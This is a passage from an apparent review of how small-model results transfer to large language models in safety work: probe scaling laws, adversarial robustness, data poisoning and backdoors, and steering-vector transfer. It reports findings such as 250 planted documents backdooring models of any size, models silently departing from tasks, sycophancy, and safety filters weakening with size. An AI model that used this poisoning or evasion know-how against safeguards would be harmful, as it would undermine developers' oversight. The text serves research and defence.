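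Suriyakumar and colleagues did reach 70 billion parameters with their own method, but it leaves the weights as they are. It uses two smaller models, one trained on the forget set and one on the retain set, and adjusts the large model's choice of each next word. If $P$ is the large model's probability for a word and $A_f$ and $A_r$ are those of the two small models, the adjusted score is

$$\log P-\alpha\,(\log A_f-\log A_r)$$

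Suppose the large model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.8 and "school" 0.2. The small model trained on the forget set gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the other small model gives 0.3 and 0.7. With $\alpha=1$, the scores correspond to 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.27 and 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.16 and 0.84, so "school" is now the more likely word.

The method would reproduce full retraining exactly if the difference between the small models were proportional to the difference that the forget set makes in the large one. The small models are therefore surrogates, and the method works only as far as this relationship transfers. When the small models had 13 billion parameters, the 70-billion-parameter model's results on TOFU's forget set came close to those of a retrained model. It scored about 62 per cent for general usefulness, compared with about 45 for the retrained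 model. This evidence is useful to a company that controls how its model runs, but the large model still contains the knowledge, and anyone who has its weights can run it without the two small models.

It is unclear whether unlearning becomes harder as models grow. Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models lost the ability to answer questions about the forgotten people but kept more of the ability to complete those people's biographies. The gap between the two tests widened with size, which would make an ordinary question test more misleading on a large model. However, the largest model they compared had only 210 million parameters. In a separate experiment on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, they confirmed that facts common in the training data are harder to unlearn than rare ones, but one model can't show a trend with size.

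## Predicting large language models from small ones

Researchers who cannot afford to experiment on a large language model often use a smaller one from the same family. The simplest method is to assume that the large model will behave the same as the small one. The alternative is to measure several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the larger size. The fitted formula is called a scaling law.

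Suppose a safety monitor has an error of 0.16 on a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 on one with 4 billion. Three ways of predicting its error on larger models give these results:

| Method | 16 billion | 64 billion | 256 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the 4-billion result | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Subtract 0.04 for each fourfold increase in size | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Multiply by 0.75 for each fourfold increase in size | 0.09 | 0.068 | 0.051 |

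The two trends nearly agree at 16 billion parameters, but at 256 billion one of them predicts a perfect monitor. The last row is a power law, the usual form of a scaling law. We can't tell from two measurements which trend is right, since both trends fit them exactly.

### A scaling law for safety probes

The most thorough test of this approach in safety research concerns probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as harmful intent from a model's internal activations. Monitoring a model with probes takes little compute, but each new model needs its own probe, and developers would like to know in advance how well it will work. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The models came from five families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

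The probes' six tasks were to tell true statements from false ones and to detect sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads). On many public datasets, a probe is nearly perfect after a few dozen examples, which leaves no trend to measure. Wu and Wei therefore built harder datasets from pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label.

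They measured a probe's error $E$ as one minus its AUROC, a standard score for classifiers. Pick one example at random from each class, such as a harmful request and a harmless one. $E$ is the chance that the probe scores them in the wrong order, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. With a million labelled examples, the error followed

$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. For truth judgement on the Qwen2.5 family, the fit gave $A=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.22$. The formula puts the error at

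$$0.15\times0.5^{-0.22}=0.175\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.15\times72^{-0.22}=0.059$$

for the smallest and largest models, and the measured errors were 0.18 and 0.056. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86. All seven Qwen2.5 models lie within 0.012 of the curve, but all seven also went into the fit, so this closeness shows only that a power law describes them well.

With fewer labels the error is higher, and Wu and Wei add a second term for that. If $D$ is the number of labelled examples, then

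$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N}$$

with $B=3{,}400$ for this task and family. A probe on the 7-billion model has a floor of 0.098. With 10,000 labels the fraction is 0.114, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114, or 0.144. Larger models need far fewer labels. The 0.5-billion model took about 8,200 to cover half the distance from guessing to its floor, and the 72-billion model took about 240. Someone who copied the small model's label requirement would therefore collect much more data than the large model needs. This second formula is less accurate than the first, with a typical miss of 0.03 and a largest miss of 0.115.

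### Predictions for models left out of the fit

The better test of a scaling law is to predict the error of a model that was not used to fit it. Wu and Wei fitted the curve to the three or more smallest models of a family and predicted the error of the next size up. They made 72 predictions across six tasks, two kinds of probe and three families. The predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 per cent. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in 54 per cent of cases.

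A margin of 0.02 is fairly generous when the error is small. For truth judgement on the 72-billion model, predictions of 0.036 and 0.076 would both fall within the margin, although each is wrong by more than a third. The power law came within 25 per cent of the true error in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for copying the error of the largest model in the fit. These figures also assume the maximum number of labels. Over the whole range, from 32 labels to a million, only 47 per cent of predictions were within 0.02.

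The advantage over copying depends on how far one extrapolates in model size. In another test, Wu and Wei used only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to predict the four larger ones. The table shows how many of the 11 combinations of probe and task they predicted to within 0.02.

| Target | Power law | Copying the 3-billion result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 | 7 |
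| 14 billion | 8 | 3 |
| 32 billion | 7 | 3 |
| 72 billion | 8 | 2 |

At 7 billion parameters, copying was as accurate as the power law, so a study that reported only the power law's success at that size could have given the formula too much credit. At 72 billion, the power law is much more accurate than copying, and predicting that far ahead also saves the most work.

The laws can also predict which of two probes will perform better. A simple probe that uses one layer at the last token outperforms one that uses every layer at every token when there are few labels, but the order reverses when there are many. Wu and Wei used models of up to 14 billion parameters to predict that the two probes would perform equally well at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model, and the measured figure was 9,100. Choosing a probe by these laws gave the better one, or one almost as good, in 82 per cent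 of 200 randomly drawn cases from all six tasks.

### Each family needs its own constants

The power law held in all five families, but its constants did not carry over between them. These are the fits for truth judgement:

| Family | Sizes fitted | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Error multiplied by, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.79 |
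| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.93 |

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 both come from Alibaba, but the error falls almost twice as steeply with model size in the newer family. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the Qwen2.5 curve would predict an error of 0.091, while the Qwen3.5 curve gives 0.055. To forecast the error in a new family, one therefore has to measure a few of its smaller models first.

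Two model sizes are not enough to estimate how error changes with size. When Wu and Wei fitted the curve to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. Over a tenfold increase in size, the error would rise by a fifth at the first value and fall by almost three quarters at the second. With four neighbouring sizes, covering roughly a tenfold range, $\alpha$ stayed between 0.17 and 0.25. Much of the literature on size and safety compares only two models, and a slope estimated that way can be very misleading.

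All these fits used base models, but a deployed monitor reads a model that has had further training. With the simpler probe, $\alpha$ was 0.30 on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, compared with 0.27 on the base versions under the same conditions. The closeness of these values is encouraging, but they cover only one task and one model family. The jailbreak examples also use public templates and simple encodings instead of text optimised to fool the probe, so the laws do not predict how a monitor will perform against an attacker who targets it.

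### Size and resistance to attack

Resistance to attack follows a less regular trend. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers for simple tasks, and counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand.

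Without any safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the task was judging whether a film review was positive, attacks succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time on the largest. When it was detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was comparing the lengths of two words. A researcher who had tested only film reviews would have wrongly predicted that larger spam filters are harder to attack.

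Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify attacked examples correctly. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example takes more compute to process. The same training runs therefore show that size helps a defender with few examples but hurts one with little compute.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute the attacker and defender need. On the spam task, when the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as the models grew. They suggest that the defender might eventually have the advantage if the trend continues. That would happen only in models larger than any they trained, and the spam results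 without adversarial training show that such trends can change direction.

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data for large ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this practice in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training models of different sizes on ten text collections. They measured each model's loss (how badly it predicts text) on six test sets. They wanted to know whether collections that gave the small models a low loss also gave a low loss to a model with 760 million parameters.

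The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the large model, although the small models took 175 times less compute to train. For models with 40 million parameters, which took 370 times less compute, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but weakened on the other two, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

A small model can be a good surrogate here even when it can't do the task. On two multiple-choice tests, the small models scored no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked the large model's. Loss can improve even when accuracy doesn't. If better training data raises a model's probability for the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.24, its loss falls, but it may still choose a wrong answer.

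Selecting individual documents required a small model closer in scale to the large one. Training the 760-million-parameter model on documents chosen by smaller models always worked much better than training it on a random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model's compute fell to about a quarter of the large one's. A surrogate that can rank ten whole collections may therefore be too small to choose documents within one of them.

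This study measured how well models predict text and answer questions, not whether they behave safely, and its large model is very small by current standards. It supports using small models to rank data sources by their effect on loss. It does not show whether a source makes a finished chatbot more toxic, because that also depends on the chatbot's later training.

### Poisoning: the count carries over

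Poisoning a model means planting text in its training data to change its behaviour. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would have to plant more documents to poison them, and very large models would be hard to poison in practice.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the assumption is wrong for at least one kind of attack. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In the training data they planted documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size.

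Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the percentage had carried over, the 13-billion model would have needed

$$250\times\frac{260\text{ billion tokens}}{12\text{ billion tokens}}\approx5{,}400$$

documents. Copying the count gives the right answer, whereas copying the percentage makes the attack look more than twenty times as demanding as it is.

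During fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered most. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Souly and colleagues caution that they tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

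*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) supports that caution. The planted text appeared in public discussions and favoured one of two entities, with no trigger phrase. Before instruction tuning, it shifted the preferences of large and small models by about the same amount. Afterwards, a 65-million-parameter model retained about 40 per cent of the shift, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15 per cent. Testing only base models would not have revealed this trend.

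Damage to a model's general quality follows yet another pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted data. If $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share, the damage was roughly

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Halder and colleagues prove that $a$ is 2 when training responds smoothly to the corruption, because the model's weights then shift in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of the shift. But their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and both $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and during training. For this outcome, a count or a formula fitted at one size therefore can't simply be applied to another.

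Whether larger models are easier to poison also depends on the model family. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 planted examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter one. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) also found larger models more vulnerable on average, but the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

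### Larger models that answer less safely

Inverse scaling means that a result gets worse as models grow. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report an example from Google's Gemma 3 family in *SSP-Bench*. They generated new harmful prompts from records of real AI incidents and had another language model judge the answers. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model, 8.6 for the 4-billion, 15.6 for the 12-billion and 14.5 for the 27-billion.

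Using the smallest model's result as the forecast would have underestimated the largest model's risk by more than half. Extending the trend would have overestimated it, since a power law fitted to the three smaller models predicts about 20 per cent. The best simple forecast would have been the 12-billion-parameter model's result.

Deniz and colleagues read answers to a separate set of harmful prompts and found that the larger model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. The smallest model's low rate may partly reflect a lack of ability, because an answer too muddled to help anyone could count as safe.

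The relation between model size and sycophancy can reverse from one generation to the next. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in generation 2.5 (1.94 versus 1.71) but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 versus 1.53). These averages include tests in which the model had instructions not to flatter or agree with false claims.

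The reversal in generation 3.0 is small and does not hold for every kind of prompt. When users demanded praise for their own intelligence or abilities and the model had no such instructions, both versions of Pro scored above 3.1 and Flash scored 2.64. Keough does not identify a cause for either direction. The judge was a Gemini 3.0 Pro model, but a judge from another company gave similar verdicts. The human check on the judge adds little because the five raters included Keough and three family members.

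Two more cases come from separate safety filters, which were less accurate at the larger size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Google's ShieldGemma classified 62.4 per cent of prompts correctly with 2 billion parameters and 54.7 per cent with 9 billion. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 59.9 per cent with 1 billion and 48.4 per cent with 8 billion. Probes, by contrast, detected harmful requests better on larger models in every family Wu and Wei tested. But each filter comparison covers only two sizes, which may not reflect the trend across a family. One pair of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, for example, showed the opposite trend to the family as a whole.

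### Why trends break

A safety score often combines what a model can do with what it chooses to do, and the two can change with size at different rates. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, separated them in a test of plans for robots. One task might be to put down a knife when a child is nearby. A formal checker determined whether each plan worked and whether it avoided danger. The share of plans that did both was close to

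$$S=F\times SI$$

where $F$ is the share of plans that work and $SI$ is the share that avoid danger, whether or not they work.

Between the Llama models with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, $F$ rose from 0.5 to 52.5 per cent, while $SI$ rose only from 41.4 to 52.0 per cent. Their product, $S$, therefore rose from 0.2 to 27 per cent. Nearly all of this more than hundredfold gain in safe plans comes from better planning ability. Extrapolating it to larger models would eventually fail, because $S$ cannot exceed $SI$ even when every plan works. The 18 open models in the study all had an $SI$ between 38 and 57 per cent. Three closed reasoning models reached 71 to 81 per cent, so something other than size can raise $SI$, but their developers have not published enough to identify what.

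An experiment on a small model could correctly predict how easily someone can remove a large model's safeguards and still greatly understate the harm that would follow. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects by its rate of compliance with harmful requests. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10 to 90 per cent at every model size. If a small model answers 30 per cent of the questions correctly, its dangerous capability rises by 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. For a large model that answers 80 per cent correctly, the increase is 0.64. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the increase did grow with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

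A model's ability can also change which cases a study counts. In one test, Howe and colleagues attacked only the harmful requests that each model had refused beforehand. The smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 56 per cent of them and the largest 98 per cent, so the two models' attack success rates were measured on different sets of requests.

Other breaks in the trend come from the scale of measurement. A probe's AUROC rises from 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.944 on the largest. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the later gains look small even while the error keeps falling at a steady rate. A test that is too easy can also hide a change. On a public leaderboard with fixed prompts, the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models scored 93.3 and 92.2 per cent for safety, a difference of 1.1 points. On new prompts written by Deniz and colleagues, the difference was 8.3 points.

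Small models can also give no sign of a difference that appears in larger ones. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measures how far models silently depart from the task they were given. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the gaps were nearly equal, at 12.7 points on safety-related material and 12.5 on capability-testing material. With 70 billion parameters, they were 44.3 and 29.9.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, is probably the hardest cause to foresee, because developers can change it at any time without changing the model's size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between families, even across several generations and sizes, although there were too few generations for the difference to be statistically significant. The paper attributes this pattern to each developer's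 post-training.

Held-out prediction can catch some of these failures. Fitting a trend to the three smaller Gemma 3 models and checking its forecast against the largest would have shown that the trend was unreliable. But the check can't catch changes that come after the held-out model. Someone who had learned from Gemini 2.5 that Pro was more sycophantic than Flash could not have tested whether this held for generation 3.0 before its release. Google could have come closer to such a test by first applying the new post-training to a few small models, but outsiders could not have done this.

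## Moving steering vectors from small models to large ones

A scaling law can predict how well a safety tool will work on a larger model, but researchers still have to build the tool for that model. Several groups have tried building it on a small model and transferring it to a larger one. The tool is usually a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to reduce flattery of users.

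The usual method needs a set of prompts $P$ that show the behaviour and a set $N$ that do not. Researchers run both sets through the model, record the activation $h(x)$ at the last token of each prompt $x$ in a chosen layer, and subtract the averages:

$$v=\underset{x\in P}{\text{mean}}\;h(x)-\underset{x\in N}{\text{mean}}\;h(x)$$

While the model writes, they add $\alpha v/\|v\|$ to its activations in that layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

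An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers and one in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so a vector from the first model cannot be added to the second model's activations. Equal widths would not be enough, because a vector copied between two randomly rotated representations loses nearly all its effect, as derived earlier. But copying can work between versions of the same model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early training checkpoints still steer the finished model.

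A related effect did not transfer between model sizes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained models on number sequences written by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. Another copy of the 7B model then showed the preference 67.7 per cent of the time, up from 2.0 per cent. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

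### A map fitted on word vectors

To move a steering vector $v$ between different models, researchers first fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) did this without running any text through the models. A language model stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary and scores each candidate next token by the dot product of that token's vector with the model's final activation. The researchers took the output vectors of 100,000 tokens from both models and used least squares to find the matrix $A$ that best maps the source vectors to the target ones. The translated steering vector is $Av$. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had already used a linear map between word embeddings to move a different kind of steering tool.

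Here is a fit with three words and two numbers per vector:

| Word | Source vector | Target vector | Output of fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.1, 2.1) |
| no | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.9, 0.1) |
| maybe | (1, 1) | (−0.7, 2.3) | (−0.8, 2.2) |

The matrix with the smallest total squared error is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.9\\2.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the source's steering vector is (1, −1), which favours "yes" over "no", the map turns it into (1, 2). Adding (1, 2) to the target's final activation raises the score of "yes" by 4 and lowers the score of "no" by 1. Adding the original (1, −1) instead would lower "yes" by 2 and "no" by 1, which favours "no". If the target used three numbers per vector, $A$ would have three rows and the fit would work the same way.

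Steering usually happens in a middle layer, not the last one. Lee and colleagues argue that the map still helps there because each layer adds its output to a running total, so part of an early change survives to the end. This is an intuition that needs testing.

One study mapped steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, corrigibility and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion version. It measured how often the 8B model was likely to choose the answer showing the behaviour over one alternative. In most cases, the mapped vectors followed the same trend as the 8B model's native vectors as steering strength increased. The study also mapped toxicity-reducing vectors between GPT-2 models and tested them on 1,199 prompts, again with mostly similar effects. It compared the mapped vectors with native vectors and with no steering, but not with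 random vectors put through the same map.

The refusal result covers less than the word "refusal" suggests. One test question asks whether there is a God, and the "refusal" is a disclaimer of personal beliefs. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction can control refusals that come from safety training, but even five cannot reliably control refusal in general contexts. Success in steering one kind of refusal is therefore weak evidence about steering the other.

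### Maps fitted on activations

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) mainly used an autoencoder instead of a matrix. This small network passes a source model's activation through an intermediate layer and is trained to output the activation that the target model computes for the same text. They tested refusal of harmful prompts, removal of backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour), and removal of a backdoor while keeping useful knowledge tied to it. They report successful transfer across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

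*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which Oozeer co-wrote, argues for requiring small public versions of large models and gives figures for the backdoor test. A vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model cut the trigger's success rate from about 100 per cent to under 5 per cent in a 1.5-billion Qwen and a 3-billion Llama, within two percentage points of the results from native vectors. *Position* also credits the method with success on seven behaviours, although the original paper's abstract names only the three tasks.

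A close match with native vectors can come from the way the map was fitted. Suppose a linear map reproduces the target's activation exactly for every prompt in $P$ and $N$, so that $Ah_S(x)+b=h_T(x)$. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

$$Av_S=v_T$$

If a map exactly fits the prompts used to make a steering vector, the translated vector is identical to the native one, whatever the two models do on other text. An exact fit is easy when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, for example 500 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports that Oozeer and colleagues trained their map on the same data they used to make the steering vectors.

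In the main experiment of *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also moved steering vectors for eleven concepts among Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a least-squares map. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last column has two figures, one for each of the other models used as the source of the vectors.

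| Behaviour and target | No steering | Native vector | Translated vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs, Llama 2 | 30.1 | 75.2 | 73.1, 75.0 |
| Preferring short-term reward, Llama 3.1 | 61.9 | 90.5 | 89.0, 90.1 |
| Preferring short-term reward, Llama 2 | 74.6 | 73.3 | 73.0, 73.6 |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 | 33.3 | 32.8 | 32.7, 33.0 |

The translated vectors match the native ones even in the bottom two rows, where neither raises the probability. The equation predicts this match for a map fitted on the steering prompts. Huang and colleagues also report that a map fitted on one concept's text can translate vectors for other concepts, and that a vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model steers the 7-billion-parameter one. The transfer across concepts is better evidence of shared structure than the close match in the table.

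Bello and colleagues fitted their map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on general text, using ten million tokens for the base models. The translated refusal vector had about the same effect as a native one, though they judged only 15 answers at each steering strength. On multiple-choice tests, the effects of translated and native vectors were also highly correlated for most behaviours. Lee and colleagues had found little similarity between the word vectors of different Gemma 2 sizes, so a poor match between word vectors does not rule out a good map between activations.

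Bello and colleagues' formula adds the map's constant term $b$ to every translated steering vector, which is questionable. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so $b$ should cancel. Adding it shifts each vector by an amount unrelated to the behaviour.

### Replications with stricter controls

In a stricter test, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on neutral sentences only. They compared translated and native vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that neither could have a larger effect just by disturbing the model more. The translated vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the native effect for truthfulness and sentiment, and 30 to 79 per cent for a vector that makes models say they do not know an answer.

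Some of this loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral ones. The three models are similar in size, so the experiment is better evidence about transfer between model families than from small models to large ones. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance score, partly because the scores were near their maximum. A translated monitor may therefore work even where a translated steering vector is weak.

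Another safeguard is to restrict the map to a rotation, which has much less freedom to reconstruct the target model's own vector. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. Across language models, a rotation recovered 92 per cent of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. They also moved a vector from a text-only Llama into the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B, and the model then described a photographed dog as an elephant. Each of these vectors promotes a single word, which is much simpler than steering honesty or refusal.

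Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used a rotation to map a refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba 7B, an architecture without attention layers. The transferred direction controlled refusal about as strongly as Falcon-Mamba's own direction, while a random direction had almost no effect. In another architecture, RWKV-6, the random direction also had a large effect, so the evidence there is weaker.

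### A target with 235 billion parameters

The largest target in these studies is Qwen3-235B. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses a steering vector to discourage a reasoning model from repeatedly doubting its own work. Vitenko made the vector on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, then moved it to three larger models with linear maps. The table gives the percentage of tokens saved and the change in accuracy in percentage points. A negative saving means longer answers.

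| Target | Tokens saved | Tokens saved, random vector | Accuracy, ordinary maths | Accuracy, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.9 | −6.6 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2 | −7.2 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1 | −3.5 | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The random vectors went through the same maps, so the maps alone do not explain the saving. (The random result for the 235B model comes from a separate set of development questions.) On the 8B model, the translated vector saved more than a native one, which saved 26.7 per cent, but Vitenko had made the two vectors by different methods. When Vitenko made the 1.7B model's vector by the same method as the native one, its translation saved 22.0 per cent, about four fifths as much as the native vector.

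The unsteered larger models solved at least 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, so those problems were too easy to show much about whether steering damaged their reasoning. On the competition problems, steered models of every size performed worse. Vitenko also had to tune the steering strength separately for each target model. At a strength of 2, rather than the 1.5 used in the table, the 235B model reached the token limit in 39 per cent of its attempts.

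### Steering that is unreliable before translation

Even a perfectly translated steering vector can be no more reliable than steering itself. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the same vector has very different effects on different inputs, and that vectors for several concepts stop working after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that in those experiments, a significant share of inputs moved opposite to the intended direction.

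An average can hide which inputs a steering vector fails on. If a vector raises a behaviour by 10 points on 70 inputs and lowers it by 10 on the other 30, its average effect is +4. A translated vector could have the same average but fail on a different 30 inputs. Bello and colleagues' comparison is useful here because they correlated the effects input by input.

In the 2024 experiments, how well steering worked also depended much more on the dataset than on the model. If so, a small model could at least show which behaviours are worth trying to steer on a large one. But when the model must choose between two answers, Huang and colleagues' vector for short-term reward works well on Llama 3.1 and not at all on Llama 2, although it shifts Llama 2's open-ended answers towards short-term reward. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly reports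 an effect in Gemma 3 12B and none in Qwen3.5 9B. The best layer also varies between models. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), vectors that change the answer's language worked in four model families, but at quite different depths.

### When translation is worth the trouble

Fitting a map on activations requires running the same texts through both models. When Bosco and Srinivasan deliberately paired activations from different prompts, a translated detector of harmful requests scored an AUROC of 0.33, worse than guessing. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports results from separate maps for 42 ordered pairs of models, and pairs that included Gemma did consistently worse. Lee and colleagues' method needs only the output vectors, but applying any steering vector still requires access to the target's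 activations, so outsiders cannot use these methods on ChatGPT.

A developer with that access could often make a native vector instead, by running the contrasting prompts through the large model once. Translation saves more work when the vector is hard to make, as with Vitenko's method, which first trains two additional models to turn activations into text and back. Translation can also help when labelled examples are scarce. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and with the same few labels from the target, Bosco and Srinivasan's translated detector caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8 per cent for one built on the target alone.

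No study described here moves a vector into a leading closed model. Vitenko's experiment covers large reasoning models, but it steers excessive checking, and we don't know whether a vector for honesty or refusal would still work after the same move. Long reasoning may make this harder, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Effects on unrelated abilities are also largely unmeasured, because Lee and colleagues tested only the behaviours they were steering and Vitenko's accuracy figures all come from mathematics.

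## Which surrogate results should count as evidence

Few of the defences, unlearning methods and steering vectors described so far have been tested on a leading commercial model, but developers and regulators still have to decide how much to infer from their results. That depends largely on whether a result is meant to show that something can happen or that it cannot.

### Attacks and defences need different evidence

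One success on the target is enough to show that an attack works, whichever surrogate was used to develop it. CLIP was used only to find the Apollo image, so the image's success against ChatGPT shows that ChatGPT had a weakness even if CLIP is a poor surrogate for it.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because it shows only that one input, or one way of making inputs, did not work. For example, M-Attack's failures on commercial models did not show that those models were safe, since O-Attack did much better with the same surrogates. The industry consortium MLCommons, in its *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, warns that its tests "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal problems, but a good score does not show that a model is safe.

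To work, a defence has to stop even the inputs an attacker chooses to defeat it. Suppose a defence fails on one input in 10,000. A thousand random tests would miss the flaw 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who tried 100,000 random inputs would almost certainly find it, and one who follows gradients may need far fewer.

A defence that holds on a surrogate may still fail on the target, because the testers may have missed an input that breaks the surrogate, or because the target may respond differently to the inputs they tried. Failure on the surrogate is stronger evidence that the defence will fail on the target, especially if the surrogate is the target's own encoder. This evidence is weaker when the surrogate is smaller than the target, because larger models needed fewer examples in adversarial training and might succeed where the smaller one failed.

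### A criterion from medicine

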